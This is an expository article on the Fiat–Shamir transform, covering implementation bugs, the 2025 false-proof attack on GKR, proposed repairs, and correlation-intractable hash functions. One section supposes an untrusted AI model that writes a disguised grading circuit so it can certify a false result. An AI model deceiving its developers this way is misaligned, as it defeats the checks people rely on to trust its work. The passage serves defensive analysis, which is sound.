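Programmers have often broken these rules, sometimes to save computing time. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the mistake, because if the prover's and the verifier's programs leave out the same value, they still compute the same challenges and every honest proof passes.

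In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a group of such flaws, named Frozen Heart, in implementations of Bulletproofs and PlonK, two widely used proof systems. According to the official record for the Bulletproofs flaw, which Orrù and Yun cite, the hash left out public values from both the claim and the proof. The remedy was to include them. A year later, Dao, Miller, Wright and Grubbs surveyed open-source code and found 36 implementations of the weak transform across 12 proof systems, so the mistake was evidently common among specialists. The remedy was again to hash the full claim and its parameters.

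The flaw that Ciobotaru and colleagues call the Last Challenge Attack is less obvious, because the hash did cover the claim. It concerned KZG commitments, which let a prover commit to a polynomial and later prove its value at chosen points. To save work, a verifier can use a final random challenge to combine several such proofs into one check. In the faulty code, the hash that produced this challenge left out some of the proofs being combined, so a malicious prover could get false claims accepted with certainty. A programmer might think the last challenge needs less care because the prover never has to answer it.

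In September 2023, auditors found the flaw in an unreleased verifier for Linea, a network that processes Ethereum transactions in batches and proves the results correct. The maintainers of gnark, the software library with the flaw, confirmed the problem and published a critical advisory in October 2023. Their fix computes the last challenge only after adding all the proofs to the hash. Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that on such a network, a forged proof could let an attacker claim other people's assets.

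A similar omission affected SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Sp1-Recursion-Circuit package*, versions before 3.0.0 drew a challenge without first hashing one of the sums that the prover sends. Version 3.0.0 includes the sum in the hash.

Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, lost part of the prover's messages while feeding them to the hash function. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46654* (May 2026) describes three related faults in one component. The component did not record the length of some inputs, ignored part of some hash values, and could turn different internal states into the same challenges, so different transcripts could lead to identical challenges. Upgrading to 0.4.3 or 0.5.3 removes the faults, which affected all versions before 0.4.3 and those from 0.5.0 up to but not including 0.5.3. GitLab rates the severity as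 medium, 6.8 out of 10.

### A common specification

For most of the transform's history, each project wrote its own version. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a research body that works alongside the internet's main standards organisation, is now developing a common specification, the draft by Orrù and Yun. The current version, number 04, dates from 2 November 2026 and expires on 6 May 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IRTF plans to publish the specification as information for developers, not as a binding standard.

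Several of its rules address the flaws described above. Orrù and Yun advise programmers to hash each message in the same function call that writes it to the proof or reads it back, so that nobody can omit a message or change the order. A verifier must reject a proof with extra bytes at the end, and each value may have only one valid encoding. The draft also provides test cases, including invalid proofs that a correct verifier must reject. These tests catch many programming errors, but a program can pass them all and still accept a carefully constructed forgery.

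The draft's account of soundness has also become more careful. Version 02 of *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), from March 2026, stated that the non-interactive proof is sound if the interactive one is. The example of four repetitions in sequence shows why this is too simple. Version 04 instead requires state-restoration soundness, in the form that also covers the prover's knowledge of the evidence. For the draft's method of building challenges from a hash function, it gives a loss quadratic in the number of hash queries. The stated loss is larger for quantum provers. Both guarantees hold only in the random oracle model.

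## Can Fiat–Shamir fail whatever hash function is used?

Yes, cryptographers have built interactive protocols that are sound, and stay sound when a random oracle supplies the challenges, but that accept false claims with every real hash function. Until 2025, every example had an artificial part that no engineer would have put into a product. That year, three researchers found the same failure in a protocol that companies were already using.

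The failures exploit the fact that a real hash function is a short program, unlike a random oracle, which nobody can write down. A table of the oracle's outputs for 256-bit inputs alone would have 2^256 rows. A prover can run the hash function inside a larger computation and then make claims about that computation. The usual random oracle proof leaves this possibility out.

### Protocols with a built-in weakness

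To replace a random oracle safely, a real function must at least prevent anyone from finding an input that stands in a rare relation to its own output, such as an input whose hash is all zeros. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) calls this property correlation intractability and proves that no function has it for every rare relation, even if a trusted party draws the function at random from a large family.

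The proof uses the hash function's own description as its input. An output y is related to an input x if running x as a program on x itself produces y. For any given x, a random oracle with 256-bit outputs returns the related value with probability at most 2^−256, so searching for an x that works is infeasible. But if x is the description of the real hash function, the function's output on x is always the related value. The argument applies only to functions that accept their own description as input, and it leaves open whether some functions are safe for particular relations.

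Canetti and colleagues constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. In their simplest example, a program reveals its secret if the oracle's answer to a message equals the output of one chosen hash function. The two practically never match when the oracle is random, but they always match when the chosen function replaces it. This example defeats only that function. The full construction defeats every hash function, and uses Micali's short certificates to keep the check efficient.

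The result showed that a scheme can have a structural flaw despite a random oracle proof, so an attack need not exploit a defect in the particular hash function. Many cryptographers had believed that such a proof at least ruled out structural flaws. However, Canetti and colleagues described their own schemes as "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same problem.

In 2001, Boaz Barak published a zero-knowledge protocol that fails in a similar way, although he had designed it for another purpose. Cryptographers usually show that such a protocol reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim by describing a simulator, a program that produces realistic conversations without any evidence for the claim. Barak's simulator relies on knowing the verifier's program. A cheating prover can't do this in a live exchange, because the verifier draws its challenges at random. After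 the Fiat–Shamir transform, the hash function replaces the verifier and its code is public, so a cheating prover can do what the simulator does.

Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, reduce the idea to a toy protocol about the output of a program. The verifier accepts if the claimed output is right, or if the program's real output contains the verifier's random challenge. In a live exchange, the second condition hardly helps a cheating prover, who must fix the program before seeing the challenge. When a hash function supplies the challenge instead, that condition makes the protocol worthless. Arnon and Yogev think this toy protocol captures essentially all the known attacks.

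Fiat–Shamir was originally used to turn identification schemes into signature schemes. Two years after Barak's result, Goldwasser and Kalai examined this use in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*. They used Barak's technique to construct secure three-message identification schemes whose signatures are insecure with every hash function. Pointcheval and Stern had proved in 1996 that such signatures are secure with a random oracle, so the transform can be secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. The schemes were again artificial. Canetti said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), "Nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way."

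### Why statistical soundness doesn't settle the matter

The schemes of Goldwasser and Kalai are only computationally sound. Statistically sound proofs looked more promising because, for any false claim and first message, even a prover with unlimited computing power can successfully answer only a small fraction of the possible challenges. In 2003, Barak, Lindell and Vadhan conjectured that a single family of hash functions could make the transform safe for all statistically sound, three-message, public-coin proofs.

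Ten years later nobody had proved it, and Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues found a reason in *Why “Fiat-Shamir for Proofs” Lacks a Proof?* (2013). Cryptographers normally prove security with a *reduction*, a procedure that would turn any successful attacker into a method for solving some hard problem, such as factoring large numbers. Most reductions are *black-box*, meaning that they use only the attacker's answers and not its inner workings. Bitansky and colleagues described an imaginary attacker with unlimited computing power, and an ordinary program that imitates it so well that no such reduction can distinguish the two. A black-box reduction would therefore also work with the imitation, and the two together would solve the hard problem efficiently. The problem would then not be hard, so the security proof would rest on a false assumption.

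This rules out black-box reductions from practically every standard assumption for a hash function meant to work with all three-message proofs. For many individual protocols, a second theorem rules out reductions from *falsifiable* assumptions, which an efficient referee can test by playing a game with the attacker. The hardness of factoring is one example, since the referee can multiply the proposed factors. A result of this second kind also covers Micali's certificates, even if the prover must pick its claim before learning the hash function.

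These results are not attacks. Bitansky and colleagues still called it "highly believable" that suitable hash functions exist for all proofs and many natural arguments, but they concluded that proving this would take unusual assumptions or a technique that uses the attacker's internal workings.

### One artificial component is enough

Many practical systems descend from Micali's non-interactive version of Kilian's argument, so a Fiat–Shamir failure there would matter more than one in an unused protocol. Bartusek, Bronfman and colleagues (2019) found two such failures in *On the (In)security of Kilian-Based SNARGs*.

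In the first, they kept the protocol and replaced the hash function used for the tree. Their replacement is collision-resistant, as Kilian's argument requires, under strong but plausible cryptographic assumptions. But they designed it so that the non-interactive version is unsound with any Fiat–Shamir hash function and with a very large class of redundant proof formats. Any format outside that class would immediately give a succinct non-interactive argument without Kilian's construction.

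The second failure can be proved without assumptions. This time the artificial part is the proof format, which is of the more flexible kind where the prover sends several long messages. With it, the transform fails for every choice of both hash functions.

Nobody would pick either component by accident. But Bartusek and colleagues showed that collision resistance and a sound live protocol, the properties engineers normally look for, don't together guarantee a sound certificate. Any proof of soundness would also have to use some other property of the tree's hash function and of the proof format.

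### How the GKR protocol works

The protocol that failed in 2025 is named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. It proves that the output of a computation is correct when the computation is written as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates form layers, each taking its numbers from the one below, down to the input. The number of layers is the circuit's *depth*.

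The verifier knows the circuit, the input and the claimed output, but not the values in between. It turns the claimed output into a polynomial and picks a random point. Suppose the circuit outputs 3 and 8, but the prover claims 3 and 9. The real output gives the line 3 + 5X, which equals 3 at X = 0 and 8 at X = 1, while the claimed output gives 3 + 6X. The two lines agree only at X = 0, so in a field with F elements, a random check misses the error with probability 1/F. At any other point, the prover has to justify a false value.

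That value depends on the layer below through a sum over its gates. The sumcheck protocol reduces the claim about the sum to claims about the lower layer's polynomial at two random points, and one more challenge can merge these into a single claim. The lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare class explains that a cheating prover has to give at least one false answer at this stage, because the verifier would notice the mismatch if the answers were all true. The false claim moves down layer by layer until it reaches the input, where the verifier can compute the right value itself.

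The versions in use today also allow a secret input, called a *witness*. The prover commits to the witness at the start and opens the commitment at one random point at the end. This lets it prove a claim such as "I have 10,000 answers that this grading program passes" without sending the answers. The protocol is attractive because the prover saves a great deal of work by never committing to the values in the middle layers.

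In theory, for a circuit with 100 layers of about a million gates each and a field of 2^128 elements, the interactive protocol has a soundness error below 2^−114. With a random oracle, a prover that computed 2^64 hashes would have a probability below 2^−59 of getting a false statement accepted. Both bounds leave out the small error of the commitment.

### False proofs for every hash function

In October 2024, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum, was preparing to offer a reward to anyone who could attack the transform when it used Poseidon, a popular hash function. According to Quanta Magazine, the foundation asked Ron Rothblum, Guy Rothblum's brother, to review a draft of the announcement. Ron Rothblum thought the wording was too loose, because some published protocols already failed with every hash function, and he was startled to learn that the foundation's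 cryptographers didn't know that work. He began looking further with Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov of the foundation, and Soukhanov suggested GKR as the target.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) proves two main theorems. The first is that, for every hash function, there is a circuit for which a prover can get the verifier to accept a proof of a false claim about the circuit's output. The circuit needs only a few more layers than it takes to compute the hash function and the commitment. The prover doesn't have to search for a lucky challenge.

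The circuit can compute the hash itself, which lets it work out the challenge the verifier will use. It can then arrange its real output so that the false claim looks correct at exactly that point. From then on, the prover is defending a true statement and can follow the protocol honestly.

Khovratovich and colleagues showed that an attack can work even against the strong version of the transform, in which the hash covers the circuit, the input, the claimed output and the commitment. Any change to the circuit then also changes the challenge, but they showed that a prover can avoid this circularity.

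An engineer would have little reason to accept proofs about a circuit that exists only to compute its own challenge. The second theorem is more worrying. For any circuit, input and desired output, there is another circuit that computes exactly the same function, but for which a prover can produce an accepting proof that the input gives the desired output, even when it doesn't. For example, a modified grading program could give every contract the same grade as the original, yet the prover could produce an accepting certificate that a failing contract had passed.

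The original and the modified program agree on every input, so no test of a program's behavior can establish that proofs about it are sound. Khovratovich and colleagues point out that any guarantee would have to depend on how the circuit is written.

Both theorems show failures of adaptive soundness, because whoever builds the circuit already knows the hash function. The paper also describes circuits that don't depend on the particular hash function, so fixing the circuit before choosing the hash function does not always prevent an attack.

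| Circuit | When a false proof is possible | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One built around a given hash function and commitment | For every hash function | The circuit does nothing useful |
| A modified copy of any chosen circuit | For any input and any desired output | Somebody must get the modified copy into use |
| One that runs any program for a set number of steps | For every hash function and commitment, if the number of steps is large enough | The circuit is too deep to be practical |
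| One that runs any smaller circuit supplied as part of the witness | If the circuit is deep enough | The commitment must have a particular structure |

The structure in the last row is common. Many elliptic-curve commitments have it, and Khovratovich and colleagues say it also arises when a system combines several hash trees in one commitment.

### The limits of the attack, and the repairs

The most important limit on the attack is depth, because the circuit must be able to compute the hash function and the commitment. Khovratovich and colleagues suggest enforcing this limit by using a hash function that takes more layers to compute or by splitting a deep circuit into shallower pieces. Splitting requires the prover to commit to some of the intermediate values, which gives up part of GKR's advantage. The researchers know of no attack on a system with these restrictions, but whether such a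 system is secure remains an open question.

The attack also depends on the GKR prover not having to commit to every step of the computation. Other proof systems require this, and the committed steps would include those of the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues have no attack on those systems, but warn that one may still exist. The signature schemes of the 1980s and 1990s are even less like GKR, because they prove one fixed kind of mathematical statement, whereas a modern proof system accepts almost any program.

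Finally, a dishonest prover may not get to choose the circuit. If the circuit is a grading program that a developer published years ago, the prover can't replace it with a modified copy unless the verifier accepts the new version.

The company Polyhedra offered a version of the affected system called Expander. The researchers notified Polyhedra in late January 2025, before posting their paper, and proposed a change to the transform. Polyhedra quickly released a patch based on their proposal. According to Quanta Magazine, the principle is that the program being proved must be less complex than the hash function, so that the program has no room for the malicious code.

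That requirement suits some applications better than others. Engineers often compress many proofs into one by proving that a verifier's program accepted them all, a technique called recursion. The verifier's program computes the Fiat–Shamir hash, so an honest circuit may contain the hash computation that the requirement is meant to exclude.

### Disagreement about the danger

Khovratovich and colleagues called the failure of a standard, natural protocol "very concerning" and asked for a major effort to study other protocols in use. Canetti told Quanta that this was "probably a pretty serious attack". Canetti argued that an attacker might slip in a modified program unnoticed, because programmers routinely adapt code to different operating systems and complex code is hard to audit. Yogev believed thieves could easily use the attack to steal money.

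Thaler admired the result but was more worried in the short term about programming errors in the transform. Thaler reasoned that real applications are unlikely to use one of the malicious programs, because other programs that do the same job would probably be more efficient, but still wanted researchers to establish how dangerous the attack is.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer, explained the paper in a series of blog posts and called the attack "real (albeit wildly contrived)" in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* introduces the attack through an imaginary proof system with one weak challenge, which lets the prover prove any false statement. Among 2^256 possible challenges, a prover would practically never hit the weak one by retrying. The attack becomes possible if the position of the weak challenge depends on the circuit's real output and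 the circuit can compute the hash. Green conceded that the resulting false claim, about a silly circuit that can never output the word "BANANAS", was disappointing. But Green noted that seemingly useless flaws in cryptographic protocols sometimes lead to useful ones, and the second theorem is an example.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was the least worried. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), he expected no practical break and described the result as extending a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived) situations". He also wrote that the result makes general security proofs for the transform impossible, but in 2003 Goldwasser and Kalai had already ruled out a theorem covering all arguments. The new result makes it much harder to separate the exceptions from real systems, because a theorem limited to "natural" protocols would now have to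 exclude GKR or restrict its circuits.

Much of the disagreement is about where circuits come from. Thaler's point is persuasive when honest engineers write several versions of a program and choose the fastest. It is weaker, and Canetti's worry fits better, when the prover supplies the only version or when the program is so large that nobody would notice one extra hash computation.

### Making the challenge too expensive for the circuit

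Arnon and Yogev published their modified transform in February 2025, about a month after the attack. They doubted that restricting circuits would be practical. Hash functions are designed to be simple, and proof systems are meant for checking large computations. The verifier also computes the hash, so if the hash had to be harder to compute than the circuit, the verifier would do more work than the proof was supposed to save.

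Their fix makes the challenge slow to produce and quick to check. After the prover's first message, the hash function produces a puzzle instead of a challenge. The prover solves the puzzle, and a second hash, which also covers the solution, gives the challenge. Solving the puzzle must take more work than running the whole circuit, so the circuit can't compute its own challenge. The prover can't give the circuit the solution as an input either, because the puzzle depends on the circuit and on the inputs the prover has already committed to. The verifier receives the solution with the proof and can check it without solving the puzzle.

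Arnon and Yogev make the prover build a large hash tree from the puzzle and open some random leaves. A solver that has done less than about a quarter of the required hashing succeeds with only negligible probability, even if it prepared for a long time before seeing the puzzle. Bitcoin's puzzles would not be good enough, because solving one means finding an input whose hash starts with a certain number of zeros, and a lucky guess can do that immediately.

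If the tree requires about a billion (2^30) hashes and the prover opens 128 leaves, the scheme would protect against circuits that can compute up to about 268 million hashes. A modern graphics card could build the tree in around a second. In the simplest version, the openings would add about 119 kilobytes to the proof. Arnon and Yogev also give a construction better suited to practical use. The protection doesn't depend on recognising whether a circuit contains the hash function, so the prover gains nothing by disguising the code.

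To prove security, Arnon and Yogev extended the random oracle model so that the circuit can also query the oracle. The known style of attack works against the ordinary transform in this model, which suggests the model captures the right danger. Their modified transform is secure there without unproven assumptions, but only for three-message protocols whose live version meets a strong form of round-by-round soundness. The modified transform also pads the hash input to keep the verifier's own program from making the same query.

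The theorem doesn't cover GKR, because GKR has many rounds and its verifier relies on a short description of the circuit, which cannot exist if the circuit contains a random oracle. Arnon and Yogev showed that the published attack no longer works in its existing form, and they regard their theorem as evidence that GKR would be safer with the change. Their method doesn't cover the most advanced version of Barak's protocol, which would need impractically hard puzzles, or the artificial tree hash of Bartusek and colleagues. An attacker could also exploit some weakness of a real hash function that their model leaves out.

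### When an untrusted AI writes the program

In most discussions of the attack, a dishonest prover has to get someone to accept a modified program. An AI model that writes the program and certifies its output doesn't need to. Suppose the model in the contract example also writes the grading program and supplies a GKR-based certificate that the program's result was "pass". The developer could compare the program with a trusted grader on thousands of contracts and find no difference. Even a computer-checked proof that the two programs agree on every possible contract would leave the certificate open to the attack, because the second theorem covers programs that agree everywhere.

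The developer therefore has to control the circuit itself. One way is to write a short, human-readable specification and have a trusted compiler turn it into the circuit. That protection disappears if the model is allowed to rewrite the compiler's output to make it faster. A prudent developer would treat the optimised circuit as new and untrusted, however well it performs in tests.

Drawing a new hash key after the model has delivered its program would stop a circuit built around one particular hash function, but it might not stop the general-purpose circuits in the last two rows of the table. If the developer uses a fixed circuit that runs whatever code the model provides, the untrusted program becomes part of the input, so the developer has to control that code too.

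This attack doesn't affect the lawyer's spot check, because a person judges each opened answer and no circuit is involved. But the protocol of Chen and colleagues also needs an argument that the committed answers lead to the model's conclusion. If a developer built that argument from GKR and a hash function, and let the model write the program that combines the answers, the model could "prove" a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, even if the lawyer found every opened answer correct. The model could not do this with a live verifier, because its program cannot compute a challenge that the verifier has not drawn yet.

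## For which proofs can a fixed hash function be proved safe?

The counterexamples that are unsafe with every hash function are arguments, which are only computationally sound. For large classes of statistically sound proofs, cryptographers have since 2016 built special hash functions and shown that the Fiat–Shamir transform is safe with them. They show, without assuming a random oracle, that anyone who could forge a certificate could also solve a mathematical problem that specialists believe to be hard. Later work extends the method to some arguments, including short certificates for ordinary computations.

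### Correlation intractability

Each hash function H_k in these results has a key k, a random string chosen once and published. A relation R is a set of input-output pairs (x, y). It is *rare*, or sparse, if for every input x, (x, y) is in R for only a negligible fraction of possible outputs y. "Negligible" means shrinking faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows.

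A family of hash functions is *correlation intractable* for R if no efficient algorithm, given a random key k, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input x such that

(x, H_k(x)) ∈ R.

A random oracle has this property for every rare relation, but Canetti and colleagues showed in 1998 that no real hash family does. Later researchers therefore looked for families that have it for one relation or one class of relations.

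### Why the key has to be long

The 1998 impossibility proof uses the hash function's own key as its input. Accepting only inputs shorter than the key prevents this, but Canetti and colleagues showed that the restriction isn't enough if the input and output together are noticeably longer than the key.

Suppose the hash function's key has 1,000 bits, its inputs have 900 and its outputs have 256. Let R be the relation that pairs each input x with every output the function gives on x under some key that begins with x. Only 100 bits of such a key are free, so R pairs x with at most 2^100 of the 2^256 possible outputs, a fraction of at most 2^−156. Even though this fraction is tiny, a prover can always satisfy R by submitting the first 900 bits of the published key as the input.

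With a longer key, a hash function can easily avoid a single relation. Canetti and colleagues describe a construction by Nissim in which the key is a list of random outputs, and the hash function returns the first one that the relation doesn't pair with the input x. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits, the list has 1,100 outputs, and the relation pairs any input with at most half of all outputs. By the union bound, the chance that the relation pairs some input with every output on the list is at most 2^1000 × 2^−1100 = 2^−100. With 256-bit outputs, the key is about 35 kilobytes. The guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

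The drawback is that the hash function must detect bad outputs by itself. In the sumcheck protocol, this requires the true polynomial, which the verifier is supposed to avoid computing. In a proof that hides the prover's evidence, it requires the contents of the prover's commitments.

### How a forgery becomes a correlation

Consider a three-message proof in which the prover sends a first message a, the verifier sends a random challenge c, and the prover sends a reply z. Fix a false claim, and let R contain the pair (a, c) whenever some reply z would make the verifier accept. These are the bad challenges. Lecture notes from Stanford give the argument for soundness, which has four steps:

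1. The live proof is statistically sound, so for every first message only a negligible fraction of challenges are bad. R is therefore rare.
2. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenge is c = H_k(a).
3. If the verifier accepts a forged certificate, the forger has a convincing reply to this challenge, so (a, H_k(a)) is in R.
4. An efficient forger would therefore find exactly the kind of input that correlation intractability rules out.

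For a proof with many rounds, the same reasoning works one round at a time if the proof has round-by-round soundness.

Step 1 fails for most arguments. If the first message is the short root of a hash tree, many lists share that root, and for almost any challenge one of them would pass. Finding that list is infeasible, but because it exists, almost every challenge counts as bad and the relation isn't rare.

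The argument also fixes the false claim before anyone draws the key, so by itself it gives only non-adaptive soundness.

### A proof with one bad challenge

The simplest case is a protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1986. The prover wants to show that a map has a route through every town exactly once, without revealing the route. It renames the towns at random and commits to the resulting map, with a separate commitment for each possible road. The verifier then flips a coin. On heads (0), the prover opens every commitment and shows that the committed map is the original with the towns renamed. On tails (1), it opens only the commitments for the roads on the route.

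If no route exists, a cheating prover can pass on heads by committing to the true map, or pass on tails by committing to an invented map that has a route, but no single commitment lets it pass on both.

If three copies run in parallel, the prover might commit to the true map in the first copy and to invented maps in the other two. It can then answer 0 in the first copy and 1 in the others, so 011 is the only one of the eight possible challenges it can answer. With 128 copies, there is still at most one bad challenge out of 2^128.

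Let f(a) be the bad challenge for the first message a. Anyone who can look inside the commitments can compute f(a) by comparing each committed map with the true one. If the commitments are encryptions, the decryption key lets them do this. Cryptographers call such a secret a *trapdoor*.

A forger has to find a first message with H_k(a) = f(a). A hash function can easily prevent this by computing f(a) and flipping its last bit. In the example, the challenge would be 010, which the prover cannot answer. But the Stanford notes point out that the hash key would then reveal f and the trapdoor inside it, so everyone could read the routes in honest proofs.

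### Hiding the bad challenge inside the key

The solution is to encrypt the function. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The hash key contains an encryption of some irrelevant function g. To hash x, one uses this key to compute an encryption of g(x), which serves as the challenge.

This hash function does not depend on f, so its safety needs a proof. Suppose whoever draws the key secretly encrypts a different function, f′, which on input x decrypts f(x) as if it were a ciphertext and flips the result. If some x satisfied H_k(x) = f(x), decrypting the left side would give f′(x), while decrypting the right side would give the opposite of f′(x). These can't both be true, so no such x exists with the imaginary key.

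The prover cannot distinguish the imaginary key from the real one without breaking the encryption. If it could find a correlation with the real key, doing so would reveal which key it had. Its chance of finding one with the real key must therefore be negligible too.

The proof needs an efficient way to compute f, since otherwise nobody could check whether the prover had succeeded. The key must also be long enough to hold an encrypted description of f′. For these reasons, most constructions cover only relations whose bad challenges an efficient program can compute with a trapdoor.

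### The assumptions, from 2016 to 2019

Constructions of correlation-intractable functions differ mainly in what they assume. Nobody has proved any of the following assumptions.

| Assumption | What it says | First used here |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | One can scramble a program so that nobody can tell it from any other program of the same length and behavior | 2016 |
| Security for key-dependent messages | Encryption protects its secret key even when it encrypts values computed from that key | 2018 |
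| Circular security | Fully homomorphic encryption stays safe after someone publishes an encryption of its own secret key | 2019 |
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Nobody can feasibly recover secret numbers from many linear equations with small random errors | 2019, in its standard form |
| Short integer solution (SIS) | Given a random table of numbers, nobody can feasibly find small multipliers, not all zero, that make its columns sum to zero modulo q | 2019 |
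| Decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) | Given g, g^a and g^b in a suitable group, nobody can feasibly tell g^(ab) from a random element | 2023, without other assumptions, for the succinct arguments discussed below |

*From Obfuscation to the Security of Fiat-Shamir for Proofs* (Kalai, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) gave the first broad positive result, a hash function that works for all statistically sound public-coin proofs with a constant number of rounds. Bitansky and colleagues had ruled out the usual kind of security proof for such a function, so the 2016 proof needed unusually strong assumptions. It assumes indistinguishability obfuscation and a way to publish a program that outputs a hidden value on a single secret input without revealing that input. Kalai and colleagues called their function "far from practical".

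Two years later, *Fiat-Shamir and correlation intractability from strong KDM-secure encryption* (Canetti, Reyzin and colleagues, 2018) replaced obfuscation with encryption. The paper assumes that an efficient attacker who sees encrypted functions of the secret key can hardly do better than guess the key. The assumption covers every function of the key, including those that no efficient program can compute, so a referee might need exponential time just to set up a test of it. The 2016 assumptions have the same weakness.

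*Fiat-Shamir From Simpler Assumptions* (Canetti, Chen and colleagues, 2018) avoided the problem by covering only relations for which an efficient program can sample bad challenges. It could then rely on an extreme form of LWE, in which every efficient attacker succeeds with probability at most about 2^−λ, up to a polynomial factor. An ordinary hardness assumption requires only that this probability be negligible. The paper also introduced round-by-round soundness and used it to prove the transform safe for the GKR protocol, under a similar assumption about homomorphic encryption.

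The theorem applies to the original GKR protocol, which is statistically sound. Khovratovich and colleagues attacked versions with a committed secret input, which are only arguments (sound against computationally bounded provers), so their attack doesn't contradict the theorem.

In 2019 a group led by Canetti published the construction with the encrypted function described above. Its weakness is that the security proof needs circular security, because f′ contains the secret decryption key. *Noninteractive Zero Knowledge for NP from (Plain) Learning With Errors* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2019) removed this requirement a few months later. In its construction, the hash key is a commitment to an irrelevant function, and the hash function turns that into a commitment to the function's value on x.

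In the security proof, the key secretly commits to f instead. The output of the hash function then has the form A·r + m, where A is a public random table, r is a list of small numbers and m encodes f(x). If the output equals f(x), then A·r + m = m, and therefore A·r = 0. The list r solves the SIS problem for the table A, so a prover that finds a correlation has solved a problem assumed to be hard. (A standard technique ensures that r isn't all zeros.)

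Peikert and Shiehian's hash key comes in two forms that nobody can feasibly tell apart. With a uniformly random key, the proofs are sound only against efficient provers and only for claims fixed before the prover sees the key. With a structured key, no correlations exist, except with negligible probability over the choice of key. Soundness then holds against provers with unlimited computing power, even if they choose their claims after reading the key. But a trusted party has to generate the structured key, whereas any public source of randomness can supply the uniform one.

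### Proofs with too many bad challenges

The 2019 constructions work well for Blum's protocol because it has only one bad challenge, but most proofs have far more. In a protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, for example, the prover claims that it can color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points share a color. The prover commits to a color for each point, the verifier picks a random link, and the prover opens the commitments at both ends.

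Suppose the network has 100 links and the claim is false. A cheating prover may have a coloring that is wrong at only one link, so it can answer 99 of the 100 possible challenges. In 10,000 parallel copies, its chance of answering every challenge is 0.99^10,000, or about 2^−145. The bad challenges are rare, but there are 99^10,000 of them, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The 2019 proofs can handle several bad challenges only by guessing which one the hash function will output. That weakens the guarantee by a factor equal to the number of bad challenges, which makes it useless here.

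Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum solved this problem in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (2021) by restricting the challenges that the hash function can produce. An inner hash function outputs a short string, and an error-correcting code expands it into one challenge for each copy. The code is *list-recoverable*, which means that for any given sets of bad challenges, one set per copy, only a modest number of short strings expand into challenges that are bad in every copy, and an efficient algorithm can find all of these strings. The inner function only has to avoid those strings, and Peikert and Shiehian's construction does this, assuming LWE is hard.

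The method works when the bad challenges form a *product*, meaning that a combined challenge is bad exactly when each of its parts is bad for its own copy of the protocol. It covers parallel repetitions of any protocol in which the prover commits to a string, the verifier picks random places in it, and the prover opens them, provided the commitments are of a suitable kind. Such commitments are at least as long as the data, so the method doesn't cover Kilian's protocol, which uses a short root.

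Under LWE, the theorem also implies that the coloring protocol stops being zero-knowledge after enough parallel repetitions, at least with the commitments that Holmgren and colleagues use. This settled a question that had been open for over 30 years. If the Fiat–Shamir transform is safe for a proof of a hard claim, the live proof cannot be zero-knowledge, because a dishonest verifier could use the hash function to choose its challenges. Zero knowledge would require an efficient program that imitates the resulting conversation without the prover's evidence. That imitation would be a valid certificate exactly when the claim is true, so anyone could use the program to tell true claims from false ones, which is assumed to be hard.

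The lawyer's spot check has a similar form. If the model encrypted each of its 10,000 answers separately instead of sending a short root, the check would become a statistically sound proof. However, the 2021 theorem requires a program that recognises bad challenges. In the contract example, that program would have to recognise correct answers, which only a lawyer can do.

### A hash function that doesn't depend on the relation

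Döttling and Mour observed in 2024 that all known constructions needed more computation as the relation became harder to compute. *Correlation Intractability for all Batched Relations* (Abram, Malavolta and Roy, 2026) gives a hash function that needs the same amount of computation however complex the relation is. This is closer to practice, where engineers choose one hash function and use it for many protocols.

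Their construction first handles products in which each part has a single bad value, even if no efficient program can compute that value. They then extend it to all product relations by *complexity leveraging*, a technique that allows guessing in the security proof by assuming that the underlying problem is harder. That problem, a variant of SIS called decomposed SIS, is at least as hard as a corresponding variant of LWE, but both variants are newer than the standard problems. One consequence is that parallel repetition of any three-message proof cannot be zero-knowledge, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

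In principle, the result could also cover the spot check with encrypted answers, if we treat the lawyer's judgement as a fixed function that no program has to compute. The practical benefit would be small, because the model would have to send all its answers encrypted and the lawyer would still have to check thousands of them.

### Short certificates for ordinary computations

Hash trees make certificates short, so a useful theory has to cover at least some arguments. The main success so far is for claims of the form "this program, run on this input for T steps, gives this output". In 2021 Choudhuri, Jain and Jin built short certificates for all such claims under LWE, provided T is at most polynomial in the security parameter. Theorists call these certificates SNARGs for P.

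The main tool is a hash tree whose key contains a hidden position. The root fixes the value at that position, so that even unlimited computing power couldn't open it differently, and someone with the trapdoor can read the value from the root. The prover can't tell which position is hidden, so it can't answer honestly there and cheat elsewhere. At the hidden position, the argument behaves like a proof, so bad challenges become rare again and the hash function of Holmgren and colleagues can avoid them.

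In *Correlation Intractability and SNARGs from Sub-exponential DDH* (2023), Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues obtained similar certificates from DDH alone, but in a stronger form than usual, which assumes that even attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time have an advantage of at most 2^(−λ^c), for some constant c between 0 and 1. The construction splits each challenge into smaller pieces and hashes them one after another, so that each piece has only one bad value to avoid. Its hash function accepts only very short inputs, so they also had to design a new kind of hash tree.

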